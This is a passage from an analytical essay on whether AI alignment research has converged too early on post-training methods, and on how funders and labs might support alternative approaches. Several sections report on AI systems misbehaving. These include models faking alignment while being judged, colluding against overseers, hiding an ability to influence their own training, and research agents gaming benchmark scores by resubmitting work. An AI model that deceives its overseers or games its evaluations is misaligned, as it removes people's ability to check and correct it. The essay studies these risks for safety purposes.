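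The charge of premature convergence therefore looks weak for failures that researchers can already measure. Trials are easy to run, and better methods get better scores. People who worry about convergence are mostly concerned with failures that are new or have never appeared in a weaker model. Chen and colleagues list such failures as a limit of their approach, since the agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark.

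### Searching under the streetlight

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, published *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem. It opens with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks most safety researchers similarly choose problems on which progress is easy, whether or not the solutions would help anyone control an AI much smarter than people.

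He attributes this mainly to selection. Suppose Alice, a newcomer, spends a few months on the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into policy. Bob spends the same months on *debate*, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

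A made-up example shows how quickly this could change a field. Suppose 500 newcomers start on a hard problem and 500 on an easy one. Each year, 10 percent of the people on the hard problem and 60 percent of those on the easy one produce results, and everyone else leaves. After two years, 5 people are working on the hard problem and 180 on the easy one, even though nobody has compared the value of the two problems.

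Wentworth adds that people flinch from a hard problem when they see no way to begin, and then find reasons why an easier one is good enough. He suspects something similar happens at AI companies, where an executive who wants to build AI quickly will listen to the safety expert whose views allow it and ignore the one who thinks it would be a disaster.

A reader who later reviewed *The Field of AI Alignment* replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". Another reviewer found the essay insightful but thought that researchers with good taste could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem. Wentworth allows that the easy problems might be the right ones. Under his selection model, a field would fill with people working on easy problems whether or not those were the right ones, so the crowding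 is not evidence that the field has chosen badly. In computer chess, Slate and Atkin were right to take the easier path and give up selective search.

The essay is best read as an account of how a field could go wrong without its researchers noticing. Wentworth says he takes it as given that alignment research *has* gone wrong, and he refers readers to earlier posts for the argument. Critics of the field also disagree about what it neglects. Wentworth uses debate, Bob's subject, as his example of an easy problem, but other researchers think debate deserves far more work because it might catch a deceptive AI that other methods would miss.

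### Safeguards that fail together

No alignment method is reliable enough to use alone, so AI companies plan to combine several, an approach called *defence in depth*. Its value depends on whether the methods fail in the same situations. Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. If they always fail in the same situations, the figure is 10 percent, the same as with one safeguard.

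Even a modest shared weakness takes away most of the benefit. Suppose all three safeguards rest on an assumption that is false 5 percent of the time, and all fail when it is. The rest of each safeguard's failures are independent. The chance that all three fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501,

or 50 times the figure for independent failures. A fourth safeguard that rests on the same assumption leaves this at 5 percent. A fourth that fails 20 percent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, reduces it to 1 percent. A field that wants layers of protection should therefore sometimes prefer a worse method to a better one.

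In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for such shared weaknesses in seven methods. Two are post-training with human feedback (RLHF) and with AI feedback (RLAIF). In *weak-to-strong training*, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. *Representation engineering* changes a model's internal activity along directions linked to concepts such as honesty. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard task into parts for AI helpers, and developers then train the next AI to match the combined performance of the person and helpers. The other two are debate and Scientist AI, Bengio's proposal for a system without goals.

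Dung and Mai asked whether each method might fail under each of these conditions:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay its safety tax, the extra cost or lost performance that comes with using it
- AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps
- models start pretending to be aligned early in their development
- AI systems collude against the people or systems checking them
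- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways (*emergent misalignment*)
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- a model learns the wrong lesson from alignment training and behaves differently in new situations

In the table, "yes" means that they consider the method vulnerable.

| Method | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Wrong lesson |
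|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

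RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have identical rows, and RLHF differs only on collusion, because people give all its feedback. The three overlap so much because each starts with a language model that already has most of its abilities and adjusts it using a supervisor's judgement of the right answer. A model that is pretending to be aligned can behave well while it is being judged. If the supervisor cannot recognise a good answer, the training rewards the wrong thing. A model may also keep traces of unpleasant characters from its original training text, and later training can bring them out.

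Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of these problems by building the system differently. A Scientist AI is designed to have no goals, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone and would not depend on alignment training. In iterated amplification, the person who divides up the tasks largely controls which skills the AI learns. But Dung and Mai expect a Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary language models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task.

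The table records Dung and Mai's judgements, which they based on how each method works and on other people's experiments. They call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and in places their text and table disagree. In the text, they write that amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, which would raise its vulnerabilities from two to four. They also count capability against Scientist AI there, but mark it "unclear" in the table. The entries for the three cheap methods are more trustworthy, because people have used those methods and can see what they share. Nobody has built a leading system with amplification or as a Scientist AI, so the short lists of weaknesses for these two methods may partly reflect limited testing.

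Dung and Mai also set aside evaluations, monitoring and control, which many alignment researchers work on. A company that relies on RLHF and also monitors its models closely is better protected than the table suggests, provided that the monitor does not share the model's blind spots. Some evidence suggests that it might share them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and found substantially more overlap for accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used another measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Part of the effect may be harmless, since good models may choose wrong answers that are nearly right. Both results come from models answering questions, and nobody knows how well they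 carry over to one AI supervising another.

This is the best argument that the field is settling too early. It depends only on the backups being too similar to the dominant method, not on that method being bad.

### Google DeepMind's case for the current paradigm

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and other safety researchers at Google DeepMind gave the fullest defence of concentrating on today's kind of AI. They assume that the current paradigm will continue to dominate, and define it broadly as systems that use learning and search to turn growing amounts of computing power and data into ability, helped by more efficient algorithms. They support this assumption with six claims, three to answer the objection that progress will stall and three to answer the objection that something else will replace the paradigm.

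The first claim is that computing power, data and better algorithms produced most past progress. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. By one estimate, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If both trends hold, the effective computing power behind the best models grows about elevenfold a year.

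They next claim that this growth can plausibly continue until 2030. A study of electricity, chip supply, data and the speed limits of large networks found that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Their third claim, that more of these inputs will keep producing more capable systems, has held up well. About sixteen months later, Chen and colleagues were using language-model agents to do alignment research.

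The other three claims concern rival approaches. The current paradigm has a head start, because companies have bought equipment for it and a workforce has trained in it. While it keeps improving, investors have less reason to pay for slow and risky alternatives, though Shah and colleagues concede that rising costs could push some investors to look for cheaper ones. Finally, Shah and colleagues know of no mature alternative that comes close to the current paradigm. They accept that this is not decisive, since science has had many unexpected paradigm shifts.

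Language models' head start and the lack of investment in their rivals amount to lock-in, and both could be true of an inferior technology. They still give safety researchers good reason to study language models if companies are locked into them, because those researchers have to protect people from the systems that companies actually build. This applies even to researchers who wish companies had chosen differently.

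But the six claims support only the bet on the kind of system, not the choice of RLHF over debate or any other way of making a language model safe. The definition is also broad enough to allow important changes. Stockfish kept its deep search when it switched from its old scoring rules to a neural network, but anyone who had built tools for reading those rules would have had to start again. A future AI could fit DeepMind's definition and still work so differently that today's probes would fail on it.

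Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if they are wrong and progress stalls, much of their research will lose its relevance, though much of the danger will also recede. If a new paradigm takes over instead, many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" and they would need to rethink the whole approach. Preparation is most valuable for this second outcome, and one way to prepare is to work on other kinds of AI system.

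### Too little time

Shah and colleagues are highly uncertain about when very powerful AI will arrive, but think 2030 is plausible. They therefore favour "anytime" methods, which a company could apply quickly to the models it already has. Some other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but it is unclear whether they would be ready in time. In the Kitcher model, short deadlines also favoured methods that could be finished sooner, because an unfinished method offers no protection.

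Uncertainty about the date weakens this argument but does not refute it. Suppose an approach needs 15 years, and there is a one in four chance of having that long. The approach is then worth a quarter of what it would be with unlimited time. That could still justify having a few people work on it if it covers a danger that nothing else does, but it would not justify moving a large part of the field.

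The alternatives' record is another reason for caution. Researchers proposed debate and iterated amplification in 2018, and seven years later Dung and Mai knew of no leading system trained with either. Agent foundations lost the institute that had done most to support it. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth said he was so confused about alignment that he didn't know which things he didn't know. The online essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* doubts that mathematical theory will help much, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions".

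Some of these programmes had only a handful of people and, like Berliner's B*, never got a full trial. Others, like Botvinnik's Pioneer, have no dependable way to measure progress. Their poor record is a good reason not to expand all of them at once, but a weaker reason to close them, especially if nobody has written down what their researchers tried.

### Does agreement mean that researchers are right?

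Convergence might also be a good sign, because a conclusion is more likely to be correct if people reach it from different starting points. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had all ended up working on basically the same problem, which was how people and machines divide the world into concepts. He called this "convergent evolution" because they had come from extremely different directions.

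Suppose there are two research directions, equally likely to be the better one, and each expert has a 60 percent chance of picking it. If three experts choose independently and agree, the chance that they are right is

0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216 / 0.280 ≈ 77 percent.

If two of them simply followed the other, it stays at 60 percent.

Most agreement in alignment research is closer to the second case. Researchers read the same papers, use the same benchmarks and often depend on the same few funders and companies. Even Wentworth's three were not fully independent. He had followed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work for years, though he pointed out that many others had done so without adopting its views. Anyone who counts agreement as evidence for post-training should also count his example as evidence for theory, which is a minority approach.

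### Where the chess comparison breaks down

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment researchers, unlike chess programmers, have neither an agreed score nor harmless failures. Researchers want to know whether a powerful AI would do serious harm if it had the chance, but nobody can safely give it that chance. They have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how strongly the results count as evidence about what a powerful AI would do.

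Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement because later experiments corrected it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. The correction took decades, but the mistake put nobody in danger. Bowkis and colleagues worry that an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

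They also describe how a body of evidence can mislead people even when every paper in it is careful. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe, but all ten assume the same theory of how models behave. Someone who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. In chess, anyone could disprove a shared false belief by building a program that won.

The comparison holds up better for the everyday work of post-training. Chen and colleagues had benchmarks and half-hour trials, which is close to what chess programmers had. As often happens when work is judged by a score, their agents sometimes cheated. The researchers caught 39 cases in 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of the same method in the hope of a luckier result. They were able to exclude those attempts only because they knew what honest work on these benchmarks looked like. When the score is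 a poor proxy, honest work can mislead people just as badly, as interpretability researchers found when they spent a year improving reconstruction scores.

Alignment research has no score like the one chess programmers had, so nobody can show that the dominant method deserves its position, and a better method would be hard to recognise. Trying a variety of methods is more valuable than it was in chess because of the harm that failure could do, but it is also harder to make time for. Alignment researchers may not have the decades that chess programmers took to return to neural networks.

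The risk of spreading a small field too thin is a good reason not to divide it equally among 70 agendas, but a weaker reason to avoid modest changes. By the rough headcount for 2025, doubling the staff on the main minority approaches would take about 3 percent of the field's people. It might be hard to find people who could do the work, because Wentworth thinks it needs roughly the technical skill of someone with a physics PhD.

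### What the two sides really disagree about

Few people on either side dispute that someone should work on language models, or that methods protect better in combination when their weaknesses differ. They disagree more about what kind of problem alignment is. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, the written version of a talk that Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute gave in October 2025, describes two extreme possibilities. In "Basinland", a system that is nearly aligned tends to settle into good behaviour with further training, and partial solutions add up. In "Adversaria", a capable system finds and exploits every gap between what its developers asked for and what they wanted, so a single weakness can be fatal.

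Someone who believes we are in Basinland has good reason to keep improving the methods that already work. In Adversaria, the calculations about safeguards that fail 10 percent of the time are far too optimistic, because they assume the safeguards fail by chance. A hostile system would look for the weakness that all the safeguards share. Irving, who also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, says that nobody knows which world we are in. He thinks the few thousand person-years spent on alignment so far have gone mostly into a handful of approaches, and that one new idea from a field such as complexity theory could change the problem completely. That has happened before in computer science, but nobody can say how likely it is here.

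The sides also disagree about how much warning there will be. Shah and colleagues expect AI to improve without large jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into it. If so, flaws in the dominant methods should appear first in systems too weak to do great harm, and the field can then change course. Bowkis and colleagues think a new ability could undermine many results at once. For example, if a model learned to influence its own training, the results of every study that assumed it could not do so would no longer hold. Gradual progress would give little warning if the first system able to do this could also hide it.

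Researchers have more recently disagreed about whether AI systems will soon explore alternative methods themselves. If they will, the field can concentrate on the dominant method now and try the alternatives later at low cost. An agent in Chen and colleagues' study cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. In about 60 hours, an agent built on a somewhat weaker model post-trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures. The released version, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent.

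That is impressive progress on problems that people had already identified and learned to measure, but it gives less reason for hope about the neglected approaches. The agents mostly followed the dominant literature, and copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things. The agents also need a score to optimize, and nobody has one for agent foundations.

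## How can funders keep minority approaches alive?

Funders also have to choose among proposals before anyone knows which will work. Many ask several experts to score each proposal, then fund those with the best average scores. Economists have studied this procedure in medicine and energy, where funders keep good records. Their results suggest that it works against unusual ideas, though the evidence is weaker than people who cite it often admit.

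### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, turned a grant competition at an American medical school into an experiment. They recruited 142 researchers and gave each 15 proposals, randomly chosen from 150, to score from 1 to 10. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or what other reviewers thought.

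To measure novelty, a librarian gave each proposal standard subject keywords, and the researchers calculated the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They fitted a straight line to the 689 reviews with enough background data and estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. But the scores did not fall steadily as novelty rose. Reviewers preferred a little novelty to none, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals.

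Nobody can assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may simply have been worse. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for the applicants' records and each proposal's subject, but concede that they cannot rule this out. They also did not track which ideas succeeded. A funder looking for a breakthrough cares more about the best few novel proposals than about the average one, and the study's data cannot show whether reviewers recognised the best ones.

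Their other finding is more certain, because reviewers were assigned at random. Reviewers were harsher on work close to their own field, and the closest reviewers scored it about a point lower than the most distant ones. A funder who sends an agent foundations proposal only to specialists in agent foundations should therefore not expect lenient scores. The specialists may well see real faults that outsiders miss, but their harsher scores will make the proposal look worse beside a post-training proposal scored by outsiders.

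### Longer grants

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put nearly all the money into the third project anyway. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007.

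Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) open *Incentives and Creativity* with this story, then ask whether funders can encourage such gambles. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder that supports people rather than projects. Its investigators usually got five years of support, a lenient first review and, if the institute dropped them, two more years of money to wind down or find another funder. The researchers compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who relied mainly on NIH grants, giving more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators.

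In Azoulay and colleagues' preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent and of papers in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. Investigators also published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before. Flops rose about as fast as papers in general, so the increase is not strong evidence of greater risk-taking, although Azoulay and colleagues read it that way. The investigators' choice of topics is better evidence, since they moved into new subjects more than the prize winners did.

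The 96 percent is probably too high. The science blog Nintil points out that the future investigators had already published more than twice as many top papers, on average, as the comparison group. Weighting can adjust for differences the researchers could measure, but not for what HHMI's juries learned by interviewing candidates and used to choose the most promising ones. HHMI also gave its investigators more money, prestige and time, and nobody can separate the effects. Its juries looked for people who already had a big success, which someone working on an obscure approach usually lacks. The study supports giving good researchers longer and freer grants, but it doesn't help much in deciding which unproven people should get them.

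### Who keeps newcomers out?

Established researchers can also discourage rivals without rejecting their proposals. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tracked small fields of biology and medicine after 452 eminent scientists died while still active. Compared with similar fields whose leading scientist lived, papers by the dead scientist's collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Most of the new authors came from other fields, drew on different earlier work, and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers.

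Outsiders were apparently reluctant to challenge a star in the star's own field. The stars do not seem to have used control over grants or journals to keep them out. After a star died, though, fewer outsiders entered the field if the star's close collaborators could influence funding or publication.

The study warns against applying its results to fields with a different structure. Alignment research is such a field, since it is much smaller and younger, and its dominant methods belong to companies more than to individuals. Still, the results give funders a reason to spread decisions among people who don't all belong to the same circle.

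### Letting one person choose

The US Department of Energy's research agency, ARPA-E, asks outside experts to score proposals but does not have to follow their scores. It hires technical specialists as programme directors for about three years and lets them recommend what to fund. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used the agency's internal records to compare the directors' choices with the proposals that would have been funded by score alone.

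For each programme, they ranked the proposals by average reviewer score and drew a line where funding would have stopped if directors had followed the ranking. One battery programme funded nine of 74 proposals, so its line fell below the ninth-best average. Of 165 completed projects, 55 percent had come from below the line. Random selection would have put the figure closer to 69 percent, so the directors did take the reviews into account. The average score predicted their choices better than the highest or lowest score did. But one enthusiastic reviewer counted for much more than one critic. When the researchers analysed the highest and lowest scores of 1,216 proposals together, an extra point (out of five) on the highest score was associated with an increase of about 16 percentage points in the chance of funding, while an extra point on the lowest made almost no difference.

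A small example shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose a funder can afford one of two proposals.

| Proposal | Scores | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 3, 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The same reviews can favor different proposals depending on how a funder combines the scores. Proposal B might win if the funder looks for the highest average or the fewest critics, while proposal A wins under a champion rule, which counts only each proposal's highest score. A funder who always averages will therefore tend to fill its portfolio with work that nobody objects to.

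Goldstein and Kearney found that projects funded despite scores below the cutoff did about as well as the others in publications, patents and commercial progress. This is reassuring evidence that directors' discretion doesn't worsen results, but the data end at the start of 2016, too early to show whether any project transformed its industry. Goldstein and Kearney also could not observe what the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have achieved. Alignment funders also lack the kind of target an ARPA-E director can set, such as the price of a battery.

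A champion rule has a weakness, because reviewers lose nothing by giving a high score. One high score is also weaker evidence of merit when a funder asks more reviewers. If each reviewer independently has a 10 percent chance of giving a poor proposal a 9, the proposal will get at least one 9 in 27 percent of cases with three reviewers and in 65 percent with ten.

*Golden tickets* deal with this by limiting how often reviewers can act on their enthusiasm. Each reviewer gets one ticket per funding round and can use it to fund a proposal whatever the others think. Feliciani (2026) distinguishes two versions in *Wildcard in the review panel*. If reviewers must use the ticket before the panel meets, nobody can talk them out of it, but they may waste it on a proposal the panel would have funded anyway. If they can wait until after the discussion, they will waste fewer tickets, but they may back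 down when they hear that everyone else dislikes the idea.

The Danish foundation Villum Fonden and the German Volkswagen Foundation use golden tickets in some of their programmes. The US National Science Foundation has been working on its own version but had published no progress report by October 2025. The think tank IFP wants more agencies to try them. Evidence will come slowly because each round produces few test cases. If ten reviewers have tickets, half of them use one and half of those tickets go to proposals that would have won anyway, a yearly round yields two or three test cases. After ten years the funder has about 25, hardly enough to detect a rare breakthrough. For now, the case for golden tickets rests on reasoning and the ARPA-E results rather than any direct trial of what they produce.

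### Drawing lots

Some funders reject the clearly weak proposals and choose among the rest by lottery. AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna mentioned this idea for her field in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017). The attraction is that reviewers can usually agree on which proposals are bad but not on how to rank the rest.

AI may have strengthened the argument for awarding grants by lottery. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* (Bulla and Mikula, 2026) reports that about 5 percent of proposals now fall below a 70 percent quality threshold, down from about 20 percent in previous years. It attributes the drop to AI-assisted writing, which improves how a proposal reads without improving the science. If nearly every proposal looks excellent, a precise ranking is mostly luck, and an open lottery would at least be quicker and make the role of luck explicit.

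Participants in one trial of partly random selection reported that it modestly improved efficiency and reduced bias, but some thought the method unfair or worried about quality. Such a trial can show how people feel about a lottery, but not whether the winners do better research.

A lottery also gives minority approaches only a fair chance, not extra protection. If ten of the 100 proposals that pass the quality check use minority approaches, and the funder can pay for 30 proposals, it will fund three of the ten on average. The quality check may already have removed the strangest minority approaches before the draw.

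### Reserving money for different assumptions

A funder that wants a particular amount of variety can reserve part of its budget, perhaps 15 percent, for minority approaches and compare those proposals only with one another. Reviewers then don't have to decide whether a theorem about agents is better than an improved monitor, which nobody knows how to do well.

Deciding which research counts as a minority approach is difficult. Topic is a poor guide, since most alignment topics start from the same kind of language model. Krakovna suggested looking at assumptions instead, such as how closely future systems will resemble present ones. By her standard, a line of research is worth pursuing if it covers a reasonable assumption that other research doesn't, even if most researchers doubt it. She gave the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an example.

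A funder could list the main assumptions behind its existing grants and ask each applicant which of them could fail without making the new work useless. It should write the list before the round opens, or applicants and staff will find a way to describe almost any proposal as different. It should also be free to carry over money set aside for minority approaches. If it must spend all of that money every year, it will fund weak proposals because they are the only unusual ones it has.

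### Agreeing when to stop

Richard Nelson argued for parallel projects, and small early grants let a funder try more ideas. With $4 million, a funder could give four groups $1 million each, or give ten groups $100,000 for a year and then give the best three $1 million each. The second plan tries ten ideas instead of four but completes three projects instead of four.

Nintil discusses a mathematical model that similarly recommends starting many projects and ending the unpromising ones early. The blog's objection is that researchers decide what to propose partly by guessing what funders will tolerate. If they expect to lose their funding after a year without results, they will propose projects that produce results within a year, and the funder will never see the slow ideas it hoped to discover. HHMI's lenient first review was an answer to this problem.

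The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because a stopping test doesn't have to require success. A theory group might agree to produce a precise statement of its problem in the first year and, by the end of the third, an example that another group can check. An experimental group might agree to compare its method with the simplest alternative, a comparison that interpretability researchers made late for sparse autoencoders. If a group fails its test, the funder pays for a few more months so it can publish what it tried and why that failed. For Botvinnik's Pioneer, this would have been an inexpensive way to guard against losing the project's lessons.

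Someone still has to judge whether a group has passed, and plans change. ARPA-E staff could alter a project's milestones, budget and timetable while it was running, according to the US National Academies. This work requires experts who stay in touch with the researchers, and a small foundation may not have enough of them.

### Several funders, and prizes

An unusual proposal is more likely to be funded if its author can take it to more than one funder. Suppose each of three funders has an 80 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it. If they judge independently, the chance that all three reject it is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. If they consult the same advisers and always agree, the chance stays at 80 percent.

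Having several independent funders also gives bad proposals more chances. If three funders each have a 5 percent chance of supporting a harmful project, such as one that mainly makes AI more capable, the chance that at least one of them funds it is about 14 percent. This matters much less for research that merely turns out to be useless.

*Regranting* is a cheap way to get more independent judges. A large donor gives several people a budget each to spend as they see fit, as the platform Manifund does, but this works only if the donor picks people who disagree.

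Funders who offer prizes don't have to judge proposals, because they pay for results. Prizes suit problems where anyone can recognise success and where competitors can afford to work unpaid until they win. Most minority approaches to alignment meet neither condition. A badly chosen prize can also strengthen the dominant method. The Fredkin Prize paid for playing strength, which gave chess programmers one more reason to build fast full-width machines. An alignment prize for the best score on a public benchmark would probably strengthen post-training in the same way.

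### What alignment funders do now

Alignment funders already use several of these tools, mostly without measuring how well they work.

Coefficient Giving relies mainly on its own specialist staff, who can support an idea without a panel's agreement. Its $40 million call for proposals in 2025 covered many topics, including new ideas for aligning superintelligent systems. The foundation also divides its overall budget among causes such as global health and catastrophic risks, which rest on different moral views, so that no single view determines all of its spending. It could apply the same principle within alignment by giving separate budgets to staff who disagree about which assumptions will hold.

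The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has the process closest to a champion rule. Several recommenders study the applications, and each estimates how valuable the first dollars to an organisation would be and how quickly that value falls as the organisation receives more. They discuss and revise these estimates. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend, each putting the next sum where they think it would do the most good, taking into account what the others have already given. An organisation that one recommender values highly can therefore get money even if the rest are indifferent. The donors see the result and make the final decision.

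The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project tries to bring outsiders into alignment research by inviting proposals from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. This fits Geoffrey Irving's view that alignment has drawn on too few kinds of expertise. The project started with £15 million in July 2025 and had £27 million by February 2026. It offers grants of up to £1 million, along with computing time. Its partners include Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is not entirely separate from the companies whose methods dominate the field.

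ARIA, like ARPA-E, hires programme directors for fixed terms and gives them wide freedom. One ARIA director designed the agency's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme around mathematical guarantees, an approach that an ordinary funding panel might have thought too ambitious. The programme gave this minority approach more money than most others have received, but it also made the approach depend heavily on one agency and its choice of director.

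These four funders differ in what they support, and Arb Research lists each as backing at most three of the seven minority approaches described earlier. If any one funder withdrew its support, most minority approaches would survive, but a few would be in serious trouble.

Funders may soon have far more money. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI own valuable shares. One optimistic estimate from 2026 was that more than $37 billion could become available within a year. That figure covers all causes, and shareholders may not sell their shares and donate the proceeds. But 1 percent of $37 billion would be $370 million, about nine times Coefficient Giving's 2025 offer.

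New money from AI lab employees will not automatically fund a wider range of approaches. Charities hoping for a share are already advised to impress the few evaluators whom these employees trust. If hundreds of donors rely on the same evaluators, the field will have more funding but no more independent judges. Many of the donors will also have spent years working on the dominant methods, and have reason to believe in them. They could add more variety by giving some of the money to regranters with different views than by each looking for the single best charity.

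### AE Studio's neglected approaches

AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 150 people, had used its profits to work on brain–computer interfaces. In late 2023 it announced that it would also explore "neglected approaches" to alignment. It argued that researchers had looked at only a small part of a very large space of ideas. The dominant approaches might be dead ends, so trying many plausible alternatives would improve the chance that somebody finds a better one.

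AE Studio listed ten ideas. Some were technical, such as copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy, training AI on signals from people's brains, and developing designs that can be proven safe. The four that were not research methods were recruiting people from other fields, starting safety businesses, lending its engineers to alignment researchers, and lobbying governments for funding. The company also planned small prizes for other people's ideas and a $50,000 competition for safety-focused businesses.

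The best-known result came from the first idea, *self-other overlap*. This training makes a model's internal activity when it considers another person resemble its activity when it considers itself, on the theory that deceiving someone requires the two to differ. In late 2024 the company's researchers reported a test in which a language model could mislead a would-be burglar about where to find a valuable object. The training cut the rate of deceptive answers from 73.6 percent to 17.2 percent in a small model, and by more in two larger models.

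This was a concrete result from an idea that few others were pursuing, produced by a group without a long record in alignment. But the test was simple, and a model that gives fewer misleading answers about a burglary may still deceive people when it has a stronger incentive. The training also uses the same kind of language model as the dominant methods. One promising experiment in the first year or so is a reasonable result for a company spending its own money, but it can't show that choosing ideas because they are neglected works better than choosing them on their merits.

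### Is money what these approaches lack?

Many ideas are unpopular because they are bad, and a funder that rewards unpopularity will attract people who are good at seeming original. AE Studio came close to this mistake when it argued for provably safe designs. It accepted that they might carry a high safety tax and gave that as a reason to spend more money on them. The argument works if research can lower the tax, but some safety taxes are inherent in the method. A funder should count neglect in an idea's favor only when the idea could plausibly succeed and would fail for different reasons from the work the funder already supports.

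A related fear is that much more money would fill alignment research with work that looks respectable but is useless. Medicine can survive a lot of useless research because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work. Alignment has no equivalent test, so mediocre researchers could come to set the standards, and newcomers would learn from them. Others reply that secure public jobs have served some difficult subjects well. France, which has many permanent research posts, has produced 13 of the 66 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, compared with 15 for the much larger United States. But checking a proof is enough to establish a result in mathematics, while a correct proof in alignment theory may still have nothing to do with real AI systems.

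This argument is a good reason not to expand every minority approach quickly. It applies equally to dominant approaches, where a rising benchmark score can obscure weak work. But it has little force against small grants with agreed tests for when to stop, because those limit how much money can go to a bad idea.

The most practical objection is that there may be too few people to fund. About 32 people were working on the main minority approaches, according to the 2025 headcount. Adding another 32 would cost $8 million a year, assuming $250,000 each including overheads. That is a fifth of what Coefficient Giving offered that year. Funders could afford this but it has not happened, so money is probably not the only constraint. Suitable researchers are scarce, and so are senior people to train them and grant-makers who can tell good theory from bad.

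Funders can affect some of this through the terms they offer. A mathematician with a permanent job is unlikely to leave it for a one-year grant, however generous, but might leave it for a five-year grant with a guaranteed wind-down period. Philip Kitcher's model also suggests recruiting people in groups, because a lone newcomer to an approach that needs six people achieves very little. A funder that offered six linked posts at one university would take a bigger risk than one that offered six separate grants, but would be much more likely to find out whether the approach works.

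## How can AI labs keep minority approaches alive?

Even a well-funded outside group depends on AI labs to test an alignment method on the strongest systems. Only the labs have the computing power for the largest training runs. They also have unreleased models, including checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), and they decide which safety methods go into their products.

Some minority approaches need help from labs more than others. A mathematician working on agent foundations can do without it for now. Researchers in developmental interpretability look for changes during training, so they need checkpoints. Iterated amplification changes how developers train a system, and only a lab could find out whether it can produce a leading model.

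### Why labs prefer methods with a low safety tax

A company bears a method's safety tax immediately, through higher computing bills, later releases or a less helpful product. The benefit is a lower chance of failures that may be rare or years away, and a rival that doesn't use the method can sell something better or cheaper until then. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year running its models, and one safety method would add 2 percent to that cost while another would add 30 percent. The second would cost $280 million a year more than the first, and the lab probably couldn't prove that it is safer.

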